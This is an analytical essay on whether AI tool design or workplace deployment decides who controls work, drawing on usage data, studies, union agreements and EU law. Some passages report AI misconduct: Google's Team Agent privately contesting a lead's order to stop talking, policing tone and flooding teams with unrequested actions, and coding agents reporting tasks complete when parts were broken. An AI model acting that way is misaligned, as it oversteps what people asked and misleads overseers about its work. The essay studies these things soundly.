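Anthropic's programming interface lets a company's own software send requests to Claude. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of business use through this interface as automation, compared with about 50% of use in its chat app. In a June report, Anthropic (2026) found that what people got from Claude depended heavily on the product. The chat app and Cowork, an agent for office work, gave more explanations than Claude Code did. These results use different measures from the 70% and 20% for Claude Code, so they cannot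 be placed on a single scale of delegation.

Design probably explains part of the gap between the chat app and the programming interface, since software can send requests when nobody is there to discuss the answer. But the two products also attract different work. In the September 2025 data, people used the chat app more for education and writing, and the programming interface more for coding and office administration. A company that wants to sort invoices automatically, for example, has decided to delegate the work before it chooses a product, and a student who wants to understand a proof will ask for an explanation in any product.

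Tasks also move between products. According to The Decoder, coding was still the most common use in February 2026, at 35%, but was shifting from the chat app to the programming interface, where Claude Code made up a growing share. Suppose users ask for a bug fix in 50 of 100 chat conversations and for an explanation in the other 50. If 25 of the bug fixes move to the coding tool, the share of chat conversations in which users delegate a task falls from 50% to 33%. Someone who looked only at the chat app would conclude that people were taking back control, even though they were delegating the same tasks as before.

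### One agent in more than twenty teams

Usage records contain little about how an agent affects colleagues who never gave it an instruction. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied Team Agent, a Google agent that could act without being asked. Over five months, Google put it into more than 20 teams, where people and the agent exchanged over 41,000 conversational turns. The agent read chats and documents, filed bug reports, scheduled meetings, summarised discussions, and sent people private advice about how they communicated. Researchers who had not helped to develop it interviewed 17 people in 11 teams, deliberately choosing some who liked it and some who did not.

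Each team had its own copy of the agent, with a separate memory, and could give it standing instructions. A team administrator chose which folders, documents and bug lists the agent could open by default. Members could give it access to more files, and anyone could stop it from reading a message or document by adding the tag #NoAgent. A team could also list the members whom the agent was allowed to message privately, or remove it from a chat. The developers set some other features themselves, including a rule that the agent could not use private conversations in group chats. One interviewee regretted this rule, saying that a good programme manager uses what people say in private without repeating it.

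People reacted very differently to similar behaviour by the agent. When an engineering lead told it to stop talking in a team channel, it messaged the lead privately to ask that such criticism be made in private. The lead was impressed and showed the message to the group. The agent also privately objected to the tone of one person's sarcastic joke, which alarmed a colleague of that person. A third interviewee now felt a need to be "super positive all the time". One person appreciated a message from the agent about work that had drifted from the team's plan, while others disliked taking direction from software at all.

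The agent changed people's work in ways nobody had requested. It mistook differences between successive versions of documents for contradictions and left so many comments that developers lost part of a morning to them. It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. It also found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, which a technical lead then approved. Some people stopped answering requests for help in the chat because, when the agent had replied, they assumed someone was dealing with the problem. Others moved sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, to channels the agent could not read.

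Many interviewees thought that the agent should earn the right to act on its own. They compared it to a junior employee, who starts with easy tasks and gets harder ones after doing those well. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," one complained. The comparison made practical sense because other people had to clean up the agent's mistakes. But the agent was harder to assess than a new colleague. It could be excellent at finding bugs and poor at judging a conversation, so success at one task was weak evidence that it would do well at another. A person who told it to respond less often could not see where it had stored that instruction.

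Some teams created their own probation period for the agent. One gave it low-stakes tasks within the team's own chat, where members could correct it before anyone else saw the result. Qadri and colleagues recommend building probation into the design, so that an agent starts with tight limits and gains autonomy gradually. The employer would still have to choose who decides when to give an agent more autonomy. A manager who sees the finished reports might be satisfied sooner than the people who correct them.

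People who had chosen to experiment with the agent tended to forgive its faults, while one interviewee who felt it was "thrust upon us" resented nearly everything it did. Every member had signed a consent form, but agreeing to join a trial that one's team has already chosen is different from asking for the tool. Another interviewee objected to the agent's private messages and did not remember anyone on the team agreeing to them. The developers had included a list to deal with this, but it protected people only if the administrator explained it and set it properly. In that case, whether the list gave anyone control depended largely on how the agent was deployed.

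The study is weaker evidence on how much teams' settings explain their different reactions. The 17 interviewees came from 11 teams, with only one or two from most, so personal taste could explain much of the variety. The developers also used feedback to improve the agent during the five months, and interviewees had used it for between a week and five months, so they may not all have been describing the same version.

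### Workers who answer for a system's decisions

Google's teams could ignore or remove their agent, but some of the 16 US workers whom Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* had much less choice. Each interview took place at the person's workplace, lasted about an hour and a half, and included a demonstration of the system. For each system, the researchers asked who made the decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it, and who bore the consequences when it went wrong. They then sorted the systems into three roles.

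| Role of the AI | Who decides | What the worker does | People interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The worker | Weighs the system's advice and answers for the decision | Six doctors |
| Arbiter | The system | Explains the decision to a customer | Five bank employees |
| Manager | The system, or a worker who is expected to follow it | Carries out the schedule or recommendation | Two crew members at a chain, a recruiting director, a marketing manager and a supply chain analyst |

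When an automated underwriting system refuses a loan, a bank employee has to tell the customer. Lee and colleagues call this an asymmetry between accountability and authority. The employee is in a weaker position than a programmer who approves an agent's code without understanding it, because the programmer still has the right to reject the code. Some interviewees could not see how a system worked, so they had tried to change its output by trial and error.

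Workers in different roles also needed different things from an explanation. Doctors wanted to check the system's advice against their own judgement. Bank employees needed reasons and alternatives they could give customers. People whose work a system directed wanted to examine and dispute its patterns over time. A vendor that added the same explanation to every product might therefore help doctors but do little for the other workers.

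We cannot tell from the study what causes these differences, because role, industry and product vary together. All the assistants were medical systems, and all the arbiters were underwriting systems in banks. Lee and colleagues chose the industries for this contrast, which helped them describe the roles. But doctors may keep the final decision because of licensing and liability rather than the software, and a bank may take the decision away from its staff to treat applicants consistently. A better test would compare two banks with the same underwriting system, only one of which allowed loan officers to overrule it.

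The systems also differ from most copilots and agents built on language models. Lee and colleagues included any system that used machine learning, analytical algorithms or fixed rules to inform a decision. The accountability without authority they describe could occur among programmers or claims handlers, but only studies of those jobs could show how common it is.

### How much room one design leaves

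Barley watched two departments use the same scanner, so he could compare them. The studies of AI at work also show plenty of variation, but mostly between individuals. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) that coding agents had produced and software projects had accepted. Core developers used agents mainly for documentation and tests, and often suggested other solutions during review. Peripheral developers gave agents a wider range of tasks and tended to accept changes even when the checks were incomplete.

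Coding agents therefore allow both close and cursory review, but it is less clear what determines who reviews closely. Core developers may review more closely than other developers because they are more skilled, will have to maintain the code, or have the authority in their position to ask for something different. The two groups may also have used different agents.

Developers can supervise only what the tool shows them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers watched an agent's output and intervened when necessary, and 41% often saw agents report that a task was complete when parts were missing or broken. When asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, developers emphasized firm limits and being able to observe the agent more than they did when asked about improvements in general.

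Vendors' updates let researchers study the same workplaces before and after a change in design. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi describes Cursor's study with Sarkar of 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, when two much stronger models became available. Weekly messages per user rose by 44%. Simple requests rose by 22% and complex ones by 68%, but the shift towards complex work began only after four to six weeks.

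Melas-Kyriazi suggests that developers needed that time to discover what the new models could do, and companies needed it to reorganise their work. If so, the shift is due partly to the design of the tools and partly to how they were deployed. Every company had access to the new models, so there was no comparison group without them. Requests about code review also rose by 51%, which Melas-Kyriazi takes as a sign that the developer's job is shifting to managing AI output. But these requests could equally mean that AI is taking over some of the reviewing.

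Records that cover a few months also cannot show what a way of using AI does to someone over a career. Caosun and Aral approach this with a model in which the same tool can have different effects depending on how much people use it. Skill grows with practice and fades when AI does the work, so a person who uses AI for a share *u* of the work ends up with 1 − *u* of their potential skill. In the simplest case, AI helps novices and experts equally, and whoever controls its use maximises the value of output over time by choosing

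*u* = [*α* − *κ*/(*δ* + *κ*)]/(2*γ*).

Here *α* is the immediate gain from AI, *κ* is how fast skill grows or fades, *δ* is how heavily the decision-maker discounts the future, and *γ* is how quickly the gains diminish as AI takes on more of the work. The worker's potential skill is set to 1.

Suppose *α* and *γ* are 1 and *κ* is 0.3. Someone with a discount rate of 0.1 would use AI for 12.5% of the work. The worker would then have 87.5% of their potential skill, and long-run output would be about 2% lower than without AI. Someone with a discount rate of 0.5 would use AI for 31% of the work, which would leave the worker with 69% of their potential skill and reduce long-run output by about 10%. Both choose AI because the early gains outweigh the later losses at their own discount rate. The model assumes that using AI erodes skill, so it isn't evidence that this happens. But if it does, a worker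 with a long career ahead would tend to choose the lower rate of use, and a manager judged on quarterly output would tend to choose the higher one.

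## What unions, works councils and courts have been able to change

When a manager wants staff to hand more work to AI than they would choose to, a union or works council can bargain over how much they hand over. The results also help show whether a tool's design fixes the roles around it. If it did, an agreement could decide only whether to adopt the tool. So if an agreement changes who decides what while the product stays the same, the change comes from how the tool is deployed.

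### What the parties bargain over

Agreements about workplace technology, such as software that scores calls in a call centre, can cover its adoption, use, settings, data and design.

| Subject | Example for call-scoring software | Who can grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Whether the call centre buys the software, and how much notice staff get | Employer |
| Use | Whether a low score can reduce pay or lead to discipline | Employer |
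| Settings | Whether supervisors see individual scores or only team averages | Employer, if the product offers the choice |
| Data | How long the employer keeps recordings, and whether staff can see and correct their records | Employer, if the product allows it |
| Design | Whether the software can score tone of voice at all | Vendor |

If the software always shows supervisors individual scores, an employer can promise not to act on them but cannot hide them. That promise may be enough to protect a worker's pay, but it is harder to enforce than a technical limit, because a supervisor who has seen a bad score may remember it when choosing whom to promote.

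American unions have mostly bargained over things that employers control. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes contract terms that prevent job losses, limit surveillance and algorithmic management, and give workers a share of productivity gains. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (2026) includes limits on surveillance and protection against displacement in its list of safeguards that unions have won. At some call centres, the Communications Workers of America has won a requirement that managers notify workers whenever they record calls, according to an article republished by Portside. An employer could meet each of these terms with its existing software.

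### Call centres under different rules

Call centres are useful for comparison because they use similar kinds of software in many countries. Since the 1990s, this software has routed calls to operators and set the pace of their work. Supervisors used to judge operators by listening to a sample of calls, but AI can now score every call.

*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a survey of more than 700 British call-centre workers in November 2025. In telecommunications and finance, 81.3% of operators worked under constant voice recording. This typically included sentiment analysis, in which software estimates the feelings expressed in a conversation. Union representatives from eight call centres said in interviews that the resulting measures could change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%.

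Some workers' scores had dropped without explanation after the software arrived. Managers and the software's developers usually said that it analysed only the technical content of a call. Many representatives suspected that it also scored tone or penalised certain accents. Many managers seemed to know little about how the scoring worked, so they could not have settled the disagreement.

In some of the call centres, an operator could ask a manager to review a call that had received a bad score, while in others a review was hard to get. Workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge a score more easily and a manager could correct it. This suggests that employers using the same kind of tool can give workers more or less power to contest its scores. But the call centres may have used different products, and a company that allows appeals may also treat its staff better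 in other ways. Pannini and Benassi report how workers felt about the tools, but not how often managers changed a score.

Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady (2022), in *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services*, compared contact centres at two similar telecommunications companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. They looked at remote monitoring and at workforce management software, which call centres commonly use to forecast demand and schedule staff. In both companies, worker representatives acted to protect workers' privacy and discretion, but they drew on different sources of power, including legal rights to joint decision-making, enforcement of data protection law, and established co-operation between unions and management.

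Representatives were strong in both companies, so this comparison cannot show what would have happened without them. *Worker Voice and Mutual Gains From Remote Performance Management* added call centres in Canada and the United States to the German case. It found that a strong collective voice encouraged managers to take a more balanced approach to managing remote workers, especially when institutions backed it. *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being* (O’Brady and Doellgast, 2021) found a similar pattern within the United States, using data on 1,894 people, interviews and focus groups. Where unions used their influence effectively, monitoring was fairer and more often used to develop workers' skills, which reduced emotional exhaustion.

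The same recording program can affect operators differently depending on whether managers use the recordings to give advice or to justify warnings. The call-centre research supports this part of the argument for the importance of deployment well. It offers less evidence on operators' discretion over the call itself, such as whether they may depart from a script. The selection problem also remains, since a company that expects resistance from a works council may buy milder software in the first place.

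Strong institutions have not kept algorithmic management out of European workplaces. IPS Journal cites an OECD survey in which an average of 79% of firms in France, Germany, Italy and Spain used such tools, compared with 90% in the United States. The American figure counts any firm with at least one tool for allocating work, monitoring performance, setting targets or supporting personnel decisions, so it does not measure how heavily firms rely on them. Still, the modest gap suggests that worker representatives in Europe have more often affected how employers use these tools than whether they adopt them.

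In *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, written for the International Labour Organization, Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025) examine why some negotiations achieve more than others. Their cases include Deutsche Telekom and IBM in Germany and the Culinary Union in Las Vegas. They argue that talks are more effective when employers cannot easily escape the agreement, when workers have support for a collective voice, and when unions include people outside the best-protected jobs. By this account, even a well-drafted agreement about software depends on other rules, such as those on outsourcing. A works council's limit on call scoring, for instance, does little if the company can move the calls to a contractor that has no works council.

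### German companies with and without early consultation

A German survey covers many more workplaces, though in less detail. According to heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*, the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin surveyed 440 companies with more than 50 employees in manufacturing and services. At over 230 of them, the researchers interviewed both management and the chair of the works council. The share of companies using AI in regular operations rose from 50% to 62% within a year.

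Management had involved the works council from the outset in about 53% of the cases studied. Employees in these companies reported stressful intensification of work significantly less often. Managers generally viewed AI's effect on job design favourably, while employee representatives feared a gradual loss of room to act.

Martin Krzywdzinski, who took part in the study, sees the results as confirming the European approach to digitalisation. He accepts that consultation can delay a new system but thinks the time is well spent. The results are consistent with his view but don't prove it. Managers who involve the works council early may already have good relations with their staff and less interest in speeding up the work. Some of the reports that work had intensified may also have come from works council chairs, who could judge a system more harshly if management had left them out. To separate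 these explanations, researchers would need companies whose managers started consulting early for an outside reason, such as a change in the law.

### What American union members say their contracts contain

*How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common union contract terms on workplace monitoring are. In early 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 1,634 American union members whether their contracts required the employer to do any of six things concerning electronic monitoring or automated tracking tools.

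About 38% of members reported at least one such term, and 42% did not know whether they had any. The most common term, which 23% reported, was notice before the employer introduced a new tool. Another 18% said the employer had to explain how it would use the data, and 12% had a right to correct the data. The remaining terms were limits on what the employer could collect, access to the data, and a right to dispute decisions based on it. Just over half of those who reported any terms had only one or two.

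None of the six terms concerns who allocates tasks, how fast people must work, or whether a worker can overrule a system's instruction. The right to dispute a decision comes closest, but a worker can use it only after the decision. The survey therefore shows how far contracts cover information and data, but not how far they cover control of the work. It also covered tracking tools, not copilots or agents that do a worker's own tasks.

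Among members, 38% agreed that they had meaningful input into how their employers used technology, and 34% disagreed. The most common single answer was "strongly disagree". About a quarter of members said they understood the tracking tools at their workplace but had no influence over technology there.

People who reported a contract term on tracking rated their input about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who reported none. The difference was 0.75 points after Hertel-Fernandez controlled for demographics, sector and union. Rights to notice, explanation, access and correction were all associated with a greater sense of influence. Limits on data collection and the right to dispute decisions were not, although they formally restrict the employer more.

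That pattern may reflect how members learn what their union has won. Every worker receives a notice or an explanation, but a worker may never learn of data that the employer did not collect. Hertel-Fernandez does not treat the association as causal. Someone who attends union meetings is more likely both to know what is in the contract and to feel influential, whether or not the contract has changed anything. The survey also did not compare members' answers with their contracts.

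The age of the contracts is another reason for caution. Among members who remembered when their union last negotiated, 51% of those with contracts from 2021 or earlier reported at least one term, compared with 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. Most of the older contracts predate the spread of generative AI, so their terms were probably written for cameras, location trackers and similar equipment. A general clause about "electronic monitoring" might cover a coding agent's logs, but it would not settle who may reject the agent's code.

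Unions that prepared to strike were about seven percentage points more likely to have such terms, as were unions that invited members to bargaining sessions. This fits Doellgast and colleagues' emphasis on collective voice, although these unions may have had more power to begin with. Workers without a union usually have no such contract. In the article republished by Portside, Doellgast says that non-union workers in the United States have no right to information about AI and see only its effects.

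### Disputes over writers, reporters and office software

The Writers Guild of America, which represents screenwriters, won terms on generative AI in the agreement that ended its 2023 strike. A studio could not require a writer to use AI, and a writer who wanted to use it needed the studio's consent. The studio also had to tell writers whether any material it gave them came from AI.

The terms on pay and credit did more to protect the writer's role. A studio normally pays less for rewriting a script than for writing a new one, so it could have saved money by generating a rough draft with AI and hiring a writer to fix it. Under the agreement, AI output did not count as literary material, so a writer who received such a draft would earn the same pay and credit as if no draft existed. Studios could still give writers AI drafts to fix, but they could no longer save on the writer's fee by doing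 so.

The agreement did not change what ChatGPT or other AI products could do. It also left unresolved whether companies may use writers' work to train AI, and the union reserved its right to argue that they may not. The case shows that an agreement can influence roles by changing what an arrangement costs, without changing the tool or forbidding the arrangement.

The union contract at the news organisation Politico required management to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI that would materially affect journalists' duties. It also required human oversight and compliance with editorial standards when AI was used in newsgathering. The union challenged AI-generated summaries of live political events in 2024 and a tool that wrote policy reports for paying subscribers. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract in both cases.

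Politico was unusual in that it had developed the report-writing tool with a start-up, Capitol AI, and offered it to its own customers. Its journalists were therefore bargaining with a company that could influence the tool's design. Requiring an editor to approve each report before it reached a subscriber would change both the journalists' role and the product. A newspaper that only subscribed to a finished tool might have had to use it as it was or drop it.

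French law requires larger employers to consult an elected staff committee before they introduce new technology, although the committee cannot veto it. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, heard a case about a company that had started piloting several AI tools before its committee had given an opinion. The company said it was only experimenting, but the court held that it had begun to introduce the tools because employees were already using them. The court suspended their use until the consultation was complete. The order delayed the tools but did not require the company to change them or follow the committee's advice.

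German works councils have a stronger right, but it depends on what a tool records. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and if the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court heard a case about a manufacturer that had issued guidelines for using ChatGPT and let employees use it in a web browser with private accounts. The works council asked the court to stop this and lost. The court reasoned that the guidelines concerned how employees did their work, which the employer may decide alone. OpenAI might record what employees typed, but the manufacturer could not see those records, so it could not use them for monitoring.

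If the manufacturer had instead bought a business version with logs that its managers could read, the works council would probably have had a right to a say. A vendor's decision to include such logs can therefore give a German works council legal power over a tool. The council can then bargain about more than the logs, because the employer needs its agreement before it can start using the tool. The Hamburg ruling also leaves a gap, since a tool that records nothing the employer can see might still change how people work, and the council would have much less power to respond.

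### European law in December 2026

Agreements and works councils bind employers, but legislation can also bind vendors, as the European Union's AI Act does. The Act's high-risk category includes AI systems that employers use for hiring, promotion and dismissal, for evaluating performance, or for allocating tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits. The vendor of such a system must design it so that a person can oversee it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The employer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system.

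The Act requires something of vendors that a union could not obtain from an employer alone. But it does not require the person who overrules the system to be the worker it affects. A call centre could comply by giving a trained manager the power to change a score, without giving operators any more say than before.

These duties do not yet apply. EU legislators postponed the start date for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026 to December 2027. Britain has no equivalent law, and Pannini and Benassi call for stricter requirements for human oversight there.

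Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data, such as the voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines say the ban doesn't cover software that infers emotion only from written text. The British representatives asked whether the software judges tone or content, and in the EU the answer would have legal consequences. A vendor could probably keep selling a version that scored only transcripts, so the ban would change the software's design without ending the scoring.

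Many copilots and agents fall outside the high-risk rules. A coding agent that only writes code does not evaluate anyone, even if it turns its users into reviewers of its code. If the employer uses the agent's logs to assess programmers, the rules may apply to that assessment. The law covers decisions about workers more fully than the division of work between people and AI.

Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that the Act also excludes management software that does not meet its definition of AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data and some automated decisions, whatever the technology. But Aloisi and De Stefano observe that an employer could comply with it and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules.

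The Platform Work Directive is more specific, but it covers only work organised through digital platforms, such as food delivery and ride-hailing apps. It requires platforms to explain their automated systems, have people oversee them, and review important decisions when a worker asks. Platforms must also inform and consult workers' representatives. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

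The proposed Quality Jobs Act could extend similar rights to ordinary employees. As of 30 November 2026, the Commission had not adopted its proposal, though Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, hoped it would do so in early December. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to require risk assessments before and during use, independent human review, and the suspension of harmful systems. They would also hold employers responsible for the software they buy and vendors accountable for its flaws.

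### Talks that begin after the purchase

Even when workers have a right to be consulted, the consultation may come too late to affect a tool's design. Pannini and Benassi found that British employers often consulted worker representatives only after deciding to adopt an AI system, which left the representatives little influence over how it would affect performance management, pay or discipline. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers gain no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before it is installed, and that bargaining should cover both its introduction and its design.

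By that stage the employer may have signed a multi-year contract, and the vendor, which alone can change some settings, is not part of the negotiations. A large customer may be able to insist on a change, as Caro-Burnett suggests, but a small company probably cannot. Representatives there would then have to bargain over targets, staffing and the consequences of a score, or try to persuade the employer to cancel the purchase.

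Some unions have tried to take part earlier. UNITE HERE, which represents American hotel and hospitality workers, began a programme on technology in 2018. The union argues in the AFL-CIO Tech Institute's *Lifting Up Worker Voice on Technology* (2026) that technology reflects the goals of the people who create and introduce it, and that workers need to take part in both. The founders of the UTOPIA project reached much the same conclusion about newspaper software. In the OECD's German experiment, workers and managers agreed on a design, but only for a simulation.

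Earlier talks are also difficult, because people may not know what a tool will do to their jobs until they have used it. Members of Google's teams could hardly have predicted that an agent's replies would make colleagues stop answering requests for help. A pilot would show such effects, but the Nanterre ruling treats a pilot as the start of deployment, and an employer that has paid for one may be reluctant to turn back. An agreement could require consultation before a pilot and again before wider use, with a right to end the contract in between. It would also need to require new talks whenever the vendor changes the model.

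## A study that could separate design from deployment

Barley compared two hospitals that used the same kind of scanner, and Bastani and colleagues compared two chatbots in one school. To measure the effects of both design and deployment in one study, researchers would have to compare at least two designs at each of at least two employers. Statisticians call this a crossed or factorial experiment. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) describes the simplest form, in which two factors each take two values.

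### An example with invented numbers

Suppose two software companies each try two coding tools, a copilot (the "assistant" in the tables) and an agent. Only the first company consults its programmers about who will write requests and how many changes each person must review. Researchers then measure what percentage of decisions about the work are made by programmers rather than by managers or the tool. The percentages in this example are invented.

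| | Employer that consults staff | Employer that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 70 | 40 |
| Agent | 50 | 20 |

Programmers at both companies have 20 fewer points with the agent than with the assistant, so the design effect is 20 points. Whichever tool they use, programmers have 30 more points at the company that consults them than at the other, so the deployment effect is 30 points.

An outside observer would seldom see all four numbers. The company that consults its staff might buy the assistant because it suits how they already work, while the other buys the agent. The observer would then see 70 with the assistant and 20 with the agent, and might attribute the whole 50-point gap to design, which accounts for only 20 points. If each company had bought the other tool, the observer would see 50 with the agent and 40 with the assistant, and might conclude that agents give programmers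 more say.

The same gap of 50 points would also appear if design fixed everyone's role:

| | Employer that consults staff | Employer that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 70 | 70 |
| Agent | 20 | 20 |

Here consultation makes no difference, as people who think that design embodies control would predict. It would appear again if design set only a ceiling:

| | Employer that consults staff | Employer that does not |
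|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 70 | 30 |
| Agent | 20 | 20 |

In this case, programmers using the agent make 20% of the decisions whatever their employer does. With the assistant, they make 70% if the employer consults them and 30% if it doesn't. Deployment therefore makes a difference of 40 points with the assistant and none with the agent, which supports the view that design sets limits and bargaining settles the rest. The original numbers don't fully support either this view or the view that tools leave control entirely open, because design matters but the employer's choice makes the same difference with both tools. If tools left control entirely open, the two rows would be identical, for instance 60% and 30% with either tool.

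Averages would hide the ceiling. The average deployment effect in the last table is 20 points, but the effect is zero with the agent and 40 points with the assistant. A regression can also mislead. If an analyst codes the agent as 0 and the assistant as 1, and includes the interaction between tool and employer, the coefficient for consultation is its effect with the agent alone, which is zero. With codes of −1 and +1, doubling the coefficient gives the average of 20. Both calculations are correct, but neither coefficient shows how the effect differs between the tools, so researchers should publish the results for all four combinations of tool and employer.

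### How large the study would have to be

Statisticians would call a ceiling an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the other. According to *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), the statistician Jerzy Neyman argued in 1935 that factorial experiments work very well only when there are no interactions. When there are interactions, researchers need the separate effects, which an experiment of ordinary size will often miss. Frank Yates replied that only a factorial experiment can detect an interaction. Yates's point matters more here because the middle position predicts an interaction, but Neyman was right that the experiment may need to be larger than usual.

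If each of the four groups has *n* independent teams, and teams within a group vary with a standard deviation of *σ*, the standard error is *σ*/√*n* for an average effect and 2*σ*/√*n* for the difference between the two deployment effects (the interaction). With a *σ* of 20 points and 25 teams per group, these standard errors are 4 and 8 points. Researchers would need 100 teams per group to reduce the interaction's standard error to 4 points.

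Researchers would also need many employers. A company can give different tools to different teams, but a works council or a habit of consultation usually covers the whole company. The study would therefore be a split-plot experiment, in which one factor varies between large units and the other varies within them. *Reconciling design-based and model-based causal inferences for split-plot experiments* (2021) analyses this kind of experiment. With ten companies, the estimate of consultation's effect depends on ten cases, even if each company has a hundred teams. Researchers could add some random variation by having each company consult some departments, chosen at random, before the tools arrive and others a year later.

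### Random assignment across several firms

Several firms could each test both designs by assigning them to teams at random. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) shows that a trial on this scale is feasible. Starting in September 2023, 66 large firms gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to a random half of 7,137 workers, and Microsoft asked the firms to keep to the assignment for six months.

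Workers with licences used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. A worker's firm explained 26% of the variation in use, and their earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained 12%. Averages also hid differences in outcomes between firms. In a Microsoft experiment with 56 firms, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) found that meeting time fell significantly at some firms and rose significantly at just as many. Training and management may explain some of these differences, but Dillon and colleagues could not observe either, and they tested access to one tool rather than comparing two designs.

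Regular users saved more than three hours a week on email, but they spent as long in meetings as before and showed no sign of taking on new responsibilities. The median worker with a licence had only one close colleague who also had one, so teams had little reason to reorganise. A design trial should therefore give a whole team the same tool. Even that may not be enough. Dillon and colleagues found few differences among workers who had more colleagues with licences, and they suspect that larger changes in responsibility need time and effort from the whole organisation.

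People may not stay with the tool they are assigned. Some workers in the comparison group got Copilot licences anyway. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) found that Microsoft engineers were much more likely to try GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, when colleagues under the same senior manager used it. The odds of trying it roughly tripled once more than a quarter of those colleagues used it. Assigning tools by department would reduce this switching but leave fewer units to compare.

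Programmers may also refuse to take part or withhold some of their tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to repeat an earlier trial in which developers did some tasks with AI and some without. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had withheld tasks for the same reason. Fewer should refuse a trial in which everybody gets a tool, although people used to agents might still keep their best tasks away from the assistant. Researchers could prevent this by drawing tasks from the team's ordinary backlog. They have less control over which companies volunteer, and employers that never consult their staff are unlikely to volunteer for a study of how little say their staff have.

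### Updates that reach every customer

When a vendor updates a product for all its customers at once, they get the same design change without researchers having to arrange it. Researchers can then compare workplaces to see whether roles change less where staff have more say.

A recent update to Claude Code changed who approves the agent's actions by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the individual and Team plans started in "auto mode" from 14 August 2026. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those it flags as dangerous, so the programmer doesn't have to approve each one. Enterprise and API customers kept the old default at first and could therefore serve as a comparison group.

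The groups are not equivalent, because Enterprise customers are probably larger and have administrators who manage the settings. People who had already set their own default were also unaffected. Researchers should keep them in the analysis, since dropping them would leave only users who had never made a choice.

The update also shows how counting decisions could exaggerate the effect of a design. Before the change, users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. If a programmer answered 100 requests and two plans in a day, auto mode would remove 98% of those decisions, but at the average rates the programmer would have refused only three of the requests. In an experiment Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command 14% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Much of the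 authority that programmers lost was therefore formal rather than real, in Aghion and Tirole's terms.

An update that the vendor later withdraws makes a better test, because any effect it has should appear and then disappear. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered how much Claude Code reasons by default before it answers, and on 7 April it reversed the change after complaints. But Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* also describes a bug introduced on 26 March that made the product forgetful, and a harmful new instruction added on 16 April. Anthropic itself had trouble telling the problems apart, and an outside researcher who knew only the first date could easily have attributed the bug's effects to the lower default.

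Existing studies of defaults mostly measure output. LeadDev reports Sarkar's finding that companies with Cursor's agent as their default merged 39% more pull requests than companies without it. The figure doesn't show whether programmers or managers chose what the merged code should do.

### Employers that switch vendors

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared two agents inside one employer. Microsoft engineers who used only Copilot CLI merged 25% more pull requests in weeks they used it than in weeks they didn't, compared with 11% for engineers who used only Claude Code. But Microsoft had given Claude Code to particular divisions and individuals, whose work may have benefited less from either agent. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot CLI.

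Microsoft then decided to cancel most of its Claude Code licences and move those engineers to Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues used only data from before the move because it would have confounded their study of voluntary adoption. For a study of design, the weeks afterwards would be more useful, since the engineers did not choose the new tool. The Decoder reports that the official reason was consolidation and that sources also pointed to savings. Neither reason has much to do with who controls programmers' work, so the selection problem is smaller than usual. But both products are command-line agents, so switching between them may change roles very little. A study could usefully follow the project managers and designers who, as Angelo (2026) reports in Fortune, had been encouraged to try coding with Claude Code. If they stopped coding when they lost access to it, the tool had widened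 their role.

The US State Department had even less choice. President Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI in February 2026, after a dispute that PBS traces to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense One (2026) reports that the department moved its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The cause had nothing to do with office work, which suits a natural experiment. However, one chatbot replaced another, and the new model's training data ended 13 months earlier than the old one's, so any change might reflect the older data rather than a different division of labour.

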